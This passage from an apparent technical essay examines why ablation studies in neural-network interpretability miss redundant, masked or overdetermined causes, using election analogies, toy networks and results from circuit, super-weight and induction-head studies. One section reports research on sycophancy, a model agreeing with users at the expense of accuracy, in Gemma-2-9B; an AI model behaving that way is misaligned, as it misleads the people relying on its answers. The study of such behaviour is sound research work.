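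All these figures depend on the assumption that a voter who deserts the winner votes for the loser. If deserters stay home instead, one vote is sufficient for the winner of the 11–0 election to win when everyone else stays home. All eleven voters must then stay home to prevent the win, so each voter's responsibility drops to 1/11. The same choice arises in ablation. Zeroing a component is like having a voter stay home, while patching in its activation from a prompt with a different answer may be like having the voter switch sides.

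Adding an option can also lengthen the list of causes. In a 17–2 vote, the 17 supporters are causes of the win under the 2001 definition and its 2005 update. Halpern reports that if a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser also become causes of the win under those definitions. If eight supporters had switched to the third candidate, the score would have been 9–2–8, and one of the losing voters joining them would have forced a tie. The 2015 definition avoids this result because nobody actually voted for the third candidate.

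### Why ablation might miss redundant causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherits the weakness of the but-for test. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers usually identify a component as a cause by changing it and checking whether the output changes.
2. When several components are each enough for an effect, changing one of them leaves the effect almost as it was.
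3. Redundancy of this kind is common in neural networks.
4. Researchers cannot test every combination of components.

It follows that they miss causes, and that the ones they miss are disproportionately the redundant ones.

The first premise fairly describes most circuit research, and the fourth follows from arithmetic. The second is true by definition for exact duplicates. Mueller extends it to graded effects by imagining two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, the third is only slightly more active than it would be with one, so removing either has little effect. The two neurons can respond to different things. For example, one might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and both would promote country names on questions about countries.

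The argument depends most on the third premise, but the support for it is indirect. Mueller points out that people can shrink trained models by pruning them, or distil them by training smaller models to imitate them, without losing much performance. That is evidence of spare capacity, but it doesn't establish that two components do the same job on the same prompt at the same time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also calls causal redundancy ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks. The evidence for preemption is more direct, since researchers have seen backup heads take over. Preemption is also easier to detect, because a researcher can ablate the causes already found and look for components that now matter, whereas with true overdetermination there is no first cause to start from.

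Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Mueller replies that some kinds of function may be stored redundantly more often than others, so researchers would miss particular kinds of mechanism. The second is that networks have graded effects, so a redundant component should still have a small effect. Mueller replies that researchers then apply a threshold and discard small effects, which again sorts components into causes and non-causes.

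The paper also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, and a single ablation can detect each component's marginal effect. The argument is therefore a sound warning, but it gives no estimate of how many causes go undetected.

### Is a removable part a cause at all?

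One could argue that ablation misses no causes here, because a part whose removal changes nothing is not a cause of the behaviour. This view has some appeal because it keeps the list of causes short and ties each one to an experiment. Halpern's 2015 definition partly matches it, since an overdetermining event is no longer a cause by itself.

The duplicate pair is a problem for this view. It implies that neither unit is a cause, yet removing both takes the output from 8 to 0. The sceptic must then hold that the pair produced the output but that neither unit contributed to it. Halpern avoids this conclusion by treating each unit as part of a joint cause.

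The sceptic's rule also does not distinguish redundant units from idle ones. If an idle unit is added to the pair of duplicates, all three units have a single effect of 0, but their conditional effects differ. Once one duplicate is gone, removing the other has an effect of 8, while removing the idle unit has no effect, whatever else is missing. A better rule is that a part is not a cause if removing it changes nothing under any contingency.

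A component that has an effect when others are ablated can contribute to the result, but it may not have done so in the intact run. Billy's throw matters if Suzy doesn't throw, and a backup head matters once the name movers have been ablated, but neither fact shows that Billy or the backup head contributed in the actual case. To find out whether a component did contribute, a researcher has to look at its output in the intact run.

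Whether a removal changes the outcome also depends on how finely the outcome is described. Halpern considers a forest fire that burns more intensely when there is both lightning and a dropped match. If the causal model includes the fire's intensity, each is a cause even under the strict definition. Similarly, measuring logits instead of answers reveals some redundant causes, but not a pair of perfect duplicates, because removing either one leaves even the logits unchanged.

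The objection holds only as a point about engineering. Someone who wants to delete a single part safely doesn't need to know whether it was contributing. But after that deletion, other parts that had tested as safe to delete may no longer be safe.

### Three counts for one kind of prediction

Oskin obtained three different counts from a single language model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The model's 46,080 components are individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single numbers within a head's output). Each count is a median over predictions where the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3.

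| Question | Count | How Oskin measured it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many components carry 90% of the prediction? | 53 | Add up contributions to the token's logit, largest first, until they reach 90% of the net total | None, as nothing is removed |
| How many can the prediction not survive losing? | 13 | Remove the largest contributors, one more each time, until the token changes | Removing equally many at random changed at most 5% of predictions |
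| How many are enough to produce it? | 8 | Zero everything else at that position and search for a small set that still gives the token | Eight random components never gave the token, in 115 predictions |

The count of 53 comes from adding up how much each component contributes to the predicted token's logit, with negative contributions counting against the total. Ignoring their signs would raise the count to 23,971. These contributions don't predict the effect of removing components. When Oskin removed the top contributors, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different.

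The 13 components are jointly necessary, though each may not be necessary individually. They are also the shortest run from the top of a ranking that changed the token, and a differently chosen group might be smaller. Oskin lengthened the run one step at a time because quicker searches are unreliable here. The median excludes predictions where no run of any length changed the token.

To find a sufficient set, Oskin started with the components whose removal changes the prediction and zeroed all the others at that position. If this lost the predicted token, usually because a member of the set was missing its input, the search restored the components that supplied that input. Once the token returned, the search removed members one at a time until removing any other would lose the token again. Of 150 predictions, Oskin excluded the 12% where the model gave the right token with everything at the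 position zeroed and those where the search failed to finish, leaving 115. The eight largest contributors alone reproduced the token on only 7% of these, so components with high contributions don't necessarily form a sufficient set.

The figure of 8 may be too high, because the search is heuristic and may return a set larger than the smallest sufficient one. It may also be too low as a typical figure, if the predictions on which the search failed rely on larger sets. The eight are sufficient at only one position, since the model processes the rest of the prompt normally. In twelve models trained by other people, the corresponding count ranged from 2 to 16.

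Eight components are enough to produce the model's answer, even though 13 must be removed to change it. In the election where deserters stay at home, one vote is likewise enough to win, but eleven voters must be absent to prevent a win. The eight components also have little to overcome, because zeroing everything else removes the components that oppose the answer.

The random controls show that the chosen components matter more than others, but not why. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed 12 selected neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, with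 no sign that they carried information about any particular city. This is less of a concern for Oskin's 13, because removing them had a similar effect whichever replacement was used.

### Why a minimal circuit need not be unique

Researchers often speak of *the* circuit for a task, which assumes that there is only one. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), for instance, defines a circuit as "the minimal computational subgraph" that is faithful to the model's behaviour.

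*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a very small counterexample. The input X is 0 or 1, with probability p of being 1. Two units copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output is Y = A or B. There are four possible circuits, and each one zeroes the units outside it:

| Circuit | Output | Probability of error | Output when X = 0 but A is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | p | 0 |
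| A only | X | 0 | 1 |
| B only | X | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | X | 0 | 1 |

Three circuits are perfectly faithful, and two of them tie for the smallest. Preferring simpler circuits can't break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Any rule that treats the two units alike must rank the two circuits equally.

More interventions can rule out both single-unit circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the full network outputs 1 but the B-only circuit still outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. Only the circuit with both units remains, and it describes the network correctly but isn't minimal. The interventions to try are obvious in a two-unit network, but finding them in a large one is an open problem, as the paper acknowledges.

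In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. Oskin found something similar in a language model by starting the search for a sufficient set from random components. About half of the resulting sets shared at least half their members with the set from the original search, but a fifth shared none.

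In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits. They looked for a set of connections that could do the IOI task with all other connections zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about 4% of their combined total. Both scored the correct name higher than the incorrect one on every prompt. Twenty circuits found this way had just 11 connections in common.

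Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. If the two circuits were duplicates, the second should still perform the task after the first is removed. But when they kept only the connections outside the first circuit, which include 93% of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The second circuit can perform the task alone, but apparently not when the other 30,000 or so connections are active. An optimiser choosing among that many connections may also assemble a computation that the intact model never performs.

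Their smallest circuit has three connections, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. It gets 86.7% of prompts right. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. In isolation, nothing steers its attention, so it may push down each name according to how often it appears. The wrong name appears twice and the right one once, so this would be enough to solve most prompts. If that is what happens, the circuit is sufficient for the task but bears little resemblance to the known mechanism.

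Removing any one of these three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two drops it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore make all three look irrelevant. Ordinary redundancy doesn't explain this, because the three connections form a chain. Removing one already breaks the chain, so if the chain were only a spare route, removing a second should do little further harm. Accuracy well below 50% suggests that removing two makes the model favour the wrong name.

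Two circuits can also differ because they come from different prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using rare tokens for some and common ones for others. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. A core shared across most token frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The same tests can detect a difference, as they did in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

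*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for variants of other tasks. The two circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence about how many mechanisms there are, and running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better test.

### How close the vote was

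The number of decisive neurons seems to depend on the margin, as the number of decisive voters does in an election. Yavuz tested this with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate name above the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

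Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the answer rarely required all twelve neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 neurons in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

Intervening on either of these separate subsets changes the answer, so both are necessary in the intact model, like two voters on the winning side of a 6–5 election. This distinguishes them from a duplicate pair, where removing one unit changes nothing. Such subsets were more common when the right answer had a small lead over the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing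 some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory.

The neurons in the exhaustive test were chosen by a method that favours strong individual effects, so most neurons that matter only in combination would already have been left out.

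## How one dominant unit hides the others

A component with a strong individual effect can hide weaker ones. Removing it may do so much damage that also removing the weaker ones makes no visible difference. Alternatively, leaving it in place may keep the output high even without them. In both cases, the effect of removing the components together differs from the sum of their individual effects.

### Additive effects and interactions

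Effects are *additive* when the joint effect of every group equals the sum of its members' single effects. Each component then costs the same to remove whatever else has gone, so a researcher could learn everything by testing components one at a time. The *interaction* of a pair measures how far the pair departs from this:

I({a, b}) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b})

In the earlier example, where the single effects were 2 and 1 and the joint effect was 5, the interaction is 2. For a larger group T, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the smaller groups inside T do not account for:

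I(T) = Σ over A ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|A|) v(A)

The sum runs over every subset A of T, and |T| is the number of components in T. The group itself counts with a plus sign, subsets with one member fewer count with a minus sign, subsets with two fewer count with a plus sign, and so on. For three components,

I({a, b, c}) = v({a, b, c}) − v({a, b}) − v({a, c}) − v({b, c}) + v({a}) + v({b}) + v({c})

The interaction of a single component is just its single effect. The joint effect of any group S is then the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets:

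v(S) = Σ over non-empty T ⊆ S of I(T)

This follows from replacing each I(T) with its definition and counting how often each v(A) appears. It appears once for every T that contains A and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of members outside A and a minus sign if it has an odd number. When A is smaller than S, exactly half of these sets T have an even number, so the v(A) terms cancel and only v(S) is left.

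Gong and colleagues use this identity, which mathematicians call Möbius inversion, to break down conditional effects too. The conditional effect of b, given that a has gone, is b's single effect plus the interaction of the pair:

v(b | {a}) = v({b}) + I({a, b})

If more components have gone, every interaction that links b to any of them also enters the sum.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the corresponding theorem for activation patching. When a researcher patches a set of components with their activations from a corrupted prompt, the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus the interactions of every subset of two or more components. The theorem always holds because it assumes nothing about the network, but for the same reason it does not predict the size of the interactions. Interactions never appear when only one component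 is patched, so single effects alone cannot determine a joint effect.

### The floor example

Consider a network whose output is

max(0, 10 − 10a − 4b − 4c)

where a, b and c are each 1 if the researcher has removed that unit and 0 otherwise. The intact network outputs 10. Removing a brings the output to 0, and removing b or c alone brings it to 6, so the single effects are 10, 4 and 4. They sum to 18, but removing all three units costs only 10, because the output cannot fall below 0.

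Removing b and c while a is still in place lowers the output by 8, which is four fifths of it. Someone who knows only the effects of removing a and of removing all three may miss this and conclude that a is the only cause, because each removal lowers the output by 10. The conditional effects seem to confirm that conclusion, since removing b or c after a changes nothing. But the difference, 10 − 10 = 0, measures the effect of losing b and c once a is gone, rather than their contribution to the intact network.

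The order of removal therefore affects how important each unit appears. Removing unit a, then b, then c lowers performance by 10, 0 and 0. Removing b, then c, then a lowers it by 4, 4 and 2, so unit a appears to be the least important of the three. Shapley values address this by averaging each unit's effect over all possible orders.

### The ceiling example

In a second network the output is

min(10, 10a + 4b + 4c)

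where a, b and c are now 1 if the unit is present. The three units supply 18 between them, but the output stops at 10. Removing a leaves 8, a loss of 2. Removing b or c leaves 14, so the output stays at 10 and the effect is 0. The single effects sum to only 2, while the joint effect is 10.

Removing b and c together also has no effect. Each matters only after a is removed, and its conditional effect is then 4. The table lists every possible ablation of both networks.

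| Units removed | Floor: output | Floor: effect | Floor: interaction | Ceiling: output | Ceiling: effect | Ceiling: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 0 | – |
| a | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| a and c | 0 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| b and c | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
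| a, b and c | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In each network, the single effects and the interactions add up to the joint effect of 10. A negative interaction between two units means that removing one has a smaller effect once the other is gone, and a positive interaction means that it has a larger one. The three-way interaction happens to be zero in both networks. If b and c had single effects of 6 each in the floor network, the single effects would sum to 22 and the three pairs would subtract 14, leaving 8, so a three-way interaction of 2 would bring the total back to 10.

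Both networks add up contributions of 10, 4 and 4, but their outputs can only span a range of 10. The output doesn't reflect the lowest 8 of the total in the floor network, or the highest 8 in the ceiling network. Whether an experiment detects the weaker units therefore depends on where it starts. If all three units are removed and one is restored, the ceiling network outputs 10 for a, 4 for b and 4 for c, so all three are detectable. The floor network outputs 2 for a and 0 for b or c.

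Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar gap for head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Restoring its normal activation in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did. Corrupting it in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth among the heads. Unit a in the ceiling network shows the same kind of gap, with an effect of 10 when restored and 2 when removed. A ceiling could explain the result for head 9.9, but other heads compensating for its corruption would produce the same pattern.

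### Where floors and ceilings come from

Many limits on an ablation's measured effect come from the metric. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, and it rarely falls far below chance, which is 25% on a test with four options. Once an ablation has reduced a model to guessing, further ablations can barely lower its accuracy.

Probabilities have limits because of the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to 1. With two possible answers and a logit difference of d, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose the logit difference is 8, with five heads each contributing 3 and other components subtracting 7.

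| Heads removed | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| 5 | −7 | 0.001 | −7.001 |

The heads are identical, but the first removal lowers the probability by 0.006, the third by 0.612 and the fifth by 0.017. Log-probability has no floor, so each of the later removals lowers it by about 3 nats. It still has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1. The logit difference has neither limit, although the network that produces it may have limits of its own.

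Huang documents a metric floor in GPT-2 small. The model gets 0.0% of simple addition problems right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy, but its log-probability for the right answer averages −7.44 nats and can still change. Addition was the control task for testing whether the five heads that most affect copying are specific to copying. If the test used accuracy, every head would pass. Removing the five heads one at a time lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on copying and about 0.27 on addition, so most of the damage was not specific to copying. In a larger rerun, the difference between the two tasks shrank from 0.139 nats to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least that large.

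Accuracy can also hide effects when it is near its ceiling. *Deneb-Vritra* measures the gap, averaging 7.5 logits in the intact model, between the scores of two competing answers. Its sweep found 21 heads that each changed this gap by more than one logit, although removing any single head barely lowers the model's accuracy.

Other limits arise inside the network. Some types of neuron have a floor because they output zero for every negative input. The attention that a head pays to all positions sums to 1, so a head that already gives 99% of its attention to one word can hardly give it more. Normalisation has a subtler effect, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose a dominant component writes a contribution of length 10 and a weaker one writes a contribution of length 3 at right angles to it. The total has a length of about 10.4, so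 after rescaling to length 1 the weaker contribution measures 0.29. Removing the dominant component raises this to 1, which more than triples the weaker contribution's influence on the next layer, although the component that wrote it has not changed.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a general condition for the interaction between a component and the information that bypasses it. This interaction is zero when the rest of the network responds linearly to the changes. Otherwise, its possible size grows with the size of the changes and with how sharply the response bends, which is very sharply at a floor or ceiling. They also checked 129 artificial transformers that a tool called Tracr builds directly from short programs. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because their true circuits are known. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component,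 so a search method that misses masked components could do well on this benchmark and still fail on a trained model.

### When accuracy has nowhere left to fall

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter language model on short stories, some of which contained a codeword the model had to recall later. Four of the 16 attention heads in the first layer appeared to do the retrieval. Xu zeroed different sets of first-layer heads at two points in training.

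| First-layer heads removed | Recall accuracy, step 800 | Recall accuracy, step 4,000 | Loss on ordinary text, step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four retrieval heads | 39.6% | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 98.2% | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 13.5% | 12.9% | 3.96 |

At step 4,000, removing the other twelve heads after the four retrieval heads lowered accuracy by only another 2.2 points. Xu concludes that the twelve contribute essentially nothing to recall. The small drop is weak evidence for this, because accuracy had little room left to fall. The same removal more than doubled the model's loss on ordinary text, so it did substantial damage that recall accuracy barely reflected. The control is better evidence, because removing four of the twelve with the retrieval heads still in place did not lower accuracy at all. The effects of b and c in the floor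 example would have shown up in such a test.

The control does not rule out a ceiling, and the results from step 800 look more like one. Removing four other heads again did not lower accuracy, but with the retrieval heads already gone, removing the remaining twelve lowered it by 26.1 points. Some of the twelve may have been weaker retrieval heads whose effect the strong four masked. The drop may also reflect general damage, since zeroing all the attention in the first layer harms everything the model does. Removing the twelve while keeping the four would help separate these explanations.

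Xu also looked for induction heads in larger models, using 2,000 sequences of random tokens. OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, got 20 of them right (1.00%). Removing its two most specialised induction heads left one right answer, and removing more heads made little further difference. Xu takes this to mean that two heads carry the model's full induction capability. But with only one right answer left, accuracy could hardly fall further, so this test could not have revealed a third or fourth contributor.

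Pythia 1B, a model of similar size, started with 81 correct answers. It had five left after Xu removed three heads, one after six and none after eleven, so the evidence for the last few heads comes from very few sequences. Its starting score was also an unreliable measure of what the model could do. Removing one random control set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, although accuracy averaged only 8.02% across eight other random sets.

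Removing a very large group can also push a metric to its floor, where further damage no longer shows. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* examines a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. Removing a control set that shared only half its heads with this group still destroyed 90.5% of the model's induction ability. In four of the paper's models, the effects of separately removing the five clearest induction heads and the rest of their group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. A floor would produce this result, but so would a chain in which the five heads and the others depend on each other.

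### Weights and neurons that break a model

The most extreme dominant units on record are single weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) zeroed one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between. When they kept this "super weight" and zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, accuracy was still 69.2%.

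The weight is in an early MLP layer, where it multiplies an unusually large input. This produces an enormous activation that stays at the same size and position through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model shifts probability towards common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects the model in other ways.

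An activation that is the same for every prompt contains no information about any particular prompt. The super weight is therefore partly like the invented neuron that looked essential under zero ablation because later layers relied on its steady signal. Zeroing the super weight shows that the model depends on its signal, but not where the model stores the fact that winters are cold.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models using the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Removing between one and six weights raised perplexity enormously in all five. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no effect, which shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for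 spikes in activations rather than for the largest weights.

The choice of metric affects how dominant these weights seem. Removing two weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-1B from 13 to 47,951 and that of OLMo-7B from 10 to 42,024. Both figures are close to the perplexity of a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. But on four-option school science questions, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, near chance, while OLMo-7B's fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a badly damaged model can still rank four fixed options correctly.

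Other researchers have found similar concentration in neurons and larger parts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies small sets of neurons whose alteration cripples a model's language abilities. Its main measure is perplexity, because it covers a wide range of those abilities. Perplexity also responds strongly to local damage, which can distort comparisons between single and joint effects. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 and two neurons each add 1 nat to the loss when removed. Removing either raises perplexity by 17, and removing both raises it by 64. Because 64 is more than twice 17, the neurons appear to reinforce each other, even though their effects on the loss just add up.

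*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) used two measures on models that describe images: perplexity and a score for how well the description matched the picture. Masking a small set of neurons in the language part ruined both. Masking neurons in the vision parts mostly lowered the match score. For images of dogs, masking 70 neurons in the module that passes visual information to the language model lowered the match score by 30%, about as much as masking 20,000 neurons in the vision encoder. Masking those 70 neurons raised perplexity only from 1.75 to 4.40, so a researcher who used perplexity alone would have thought them fairly unimportant.

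Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP layer into many separate networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role in open models of this type. Some behaviours are less concentrated. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the ten strongest of 448 heads account for 29% of the summed positive single effects, and the strongest twenty for 44%.

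### Joint effects compared with summed single effects

Dividing a group's joint effect by the sum of its single effects gives a quick check for interactions. The ratio is 1 if the effects are additive, 0.56 in the floor example and 5 in the ceiling example. Several recent experiments provide the figures needed to calculate it.

| Components removed | Measure | Sum of the parts' effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
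|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers and eight backup heads, GPT-2 small | Logit difference | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Four codeword-retrieval heads, 51-million-parameter model | Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| The IOI circuit and all other heads, as two groups, GPT-2 small | Logit difference | 6.19 | 3.68 | 0.59 |
| Heads 22.9 and 22.3, Gemma-2-9B | KL divergence | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| Heads 22.3 and 18.5, Gemma-2-9B | KL divergence | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
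| Six selected heads, Gemma-2-9B | KL divergence | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Ten selected heads, Gemma-2-9B | KL divergence | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

The first row comes from Gong and colleagues and the second from Xu. In both, the effects of ablating single units understate the group's effect by almost half, and the ceiling example understates it by more. Ablating the strongest codeword head alone lowered accuracy by 24.7 points, while ablating the weakest lowered it by 1.2. A threshold of 5 points would have included only two of the four heads.

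The third row, from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, has a ratio close to that of the floor example, but a floor cannot be the cause. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads therefore help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched. Their conditional effect was −1.08, whereas at a floor it would have been zero. Patching all the heads did less damage than patching the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. A ratio below 1 shows that effects either overlap or oppose each other, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

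The last four rows come from *Gotta Catch them all*, in which Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B a persona that values social harmony, removed attention heads, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They describe pairs with ratios below 1 as redundant, meaning that one head can compensate for the loss of the other. This is doubtful, because two heads that can replace each other have a joint effect larger than the sum of their single effects, as in the duplicate pair. Removing head 22.3 alone changed the predictions by 0.007, but removing it with head 18.5 changed them by only 0.002. The second removal must have undone much of the first, which suggests that the two heads push the output in opposite directions.

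The ratios above 1 are also less informative than they look. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads change the logits in the same way and their changes add up, the joint change is twice as large as either head's alone and the divergence is four times as large, which gives a ratio of 2. If their changes are exactly opposite, the ratio is 0. The ratios of the six pairs that Jain and colleagues report run from 0.16 to 1.74, so additive effects on the logits could produce all of them. Testing for interactions would require measuring the changes in the logits themselves.

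### Does a dominant unit make the rest irrelevant?

An engineer who only wants to switch a behaviour off can reasonably stop after finding one unit whose removal destroys it, and treat the other units as irrelevant. In the floor network, removing units b and c has no further effect on the behaviour once unit a is gone.

One unit can account for the whole loss without making the others causally irrelevant, because several units can each account for it. Suppose that units a, b and c pass a signal along a chain, and that the output is 10. Removing any one of them reduces the output to 0, and so does removing all three. If a's effect made b and c irrelevant, then by the same reasoning b's effect would make a and c irrelevant, which leads to the contradiction that no unit is the cause.

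Trained models contain such chains. When Xu removed three induction heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy on the repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. Removing eight other heads instead, all previous-token heads, reduced it to zero. Removing either group eliminates almost all the accuracy because the induction heads use information that the previous-token heads supply. The IOI circuit has the same structure, with four S-inhibition heads that rely on nine earlier heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs.

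The super weight is also necessary but not sufficient. Llama-7B can't produce sensible text without it, but also needs a great many of its other weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy on science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer instead raised it to 64.2%. This evidence is indirect, because it shows which weights are useful to change rather than which ones the original model relies on, but it counts against the idea that a model's abilities reside in its most conspicuous weights.

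To find out whether b is idle, a researcher has to remove it both with a in place and with a gone. In the floor network, removing b has an effect of 4 with a in place and 0 with a gone. In the ceiling network, the effects are 0 and 4, and for an idle unit both are 0. Either test alone would therefore mistake b for an idle unit in one of the two networks. Even two zeros don't prove that b is idle, because a third unit may be doing the same work.

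## How duplicated work hides causes

In the ceiling example, one unit could fill the whole output range alone. In the duplicate pair, either unit can. Each supplies 8 and the output stops at 8, so the output is

min(8, 8a + 8b)

where a and b are 1 if the unit is present. Both single effects are 0, so the joint effect of 8 is all interaction, and a researcher who ablates units one at a time will list neither.

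Ablating two units together shows their joint effect, but not how many of them produce it. With only two units, ablating each one alone shows how many contribute. If the joint effect is 8, the single effects are 0 and 0 for duplicates, 4 and 4 for two equal contributors, and 8 and 0 when one unit is idle. In a larger group, single effects may not be enough. Suppose a researcher ablates ten heads together and finds an effect of 8, although each head has a single effect of 0. The group might contain anywhere from two duplicates and eight idle heads to ten copies of the same head. Gong and colleagues show that scores computed for one unit at a time in the intact model can also fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

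### Three copies

Testing every pair doesn't help if there is a third copy. The output is now 8 as long as any of the three units remains. Removing any one or two units doesn't change the output, but removing all three lowers it by 8. The single effects and the pairwise interactions are therefore all 0, and the three-way interaction is 8. With n copies, removing fewer than n of them has no effect on the output.

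GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads and about 17 million groups of four, so an exhaustive search needs far more tests with each extra copy. Removing the units in sequence is quick but misleading. If removing a, then b, then c lowers performance by 0, 0 and 8, c looks like the only cause, but a would if the order were reversed.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. In one case, removing any single head left accuracy unchanged at 0.95. Destroying the capability required removing one or two heads in small models and early checkpoints, and three in large models and late checkpoints. Where removing a single head still disrupted the capability, removing an identified head left a median of 5% of it, while removing a random other head left 99% to 102%.

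The smallest destructive group can contain far fewer heads than the behaviour involves. Suppose a behaviour has two steps, with three interchangeable heads for the first and five for the second. Removing the three heads of the first step destroys the behaviour, although eight heads take part in it. *The Kinetics of Training* acknowledges this, describing its measure as a minimum over the links of a chain.

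### Noising and denoising

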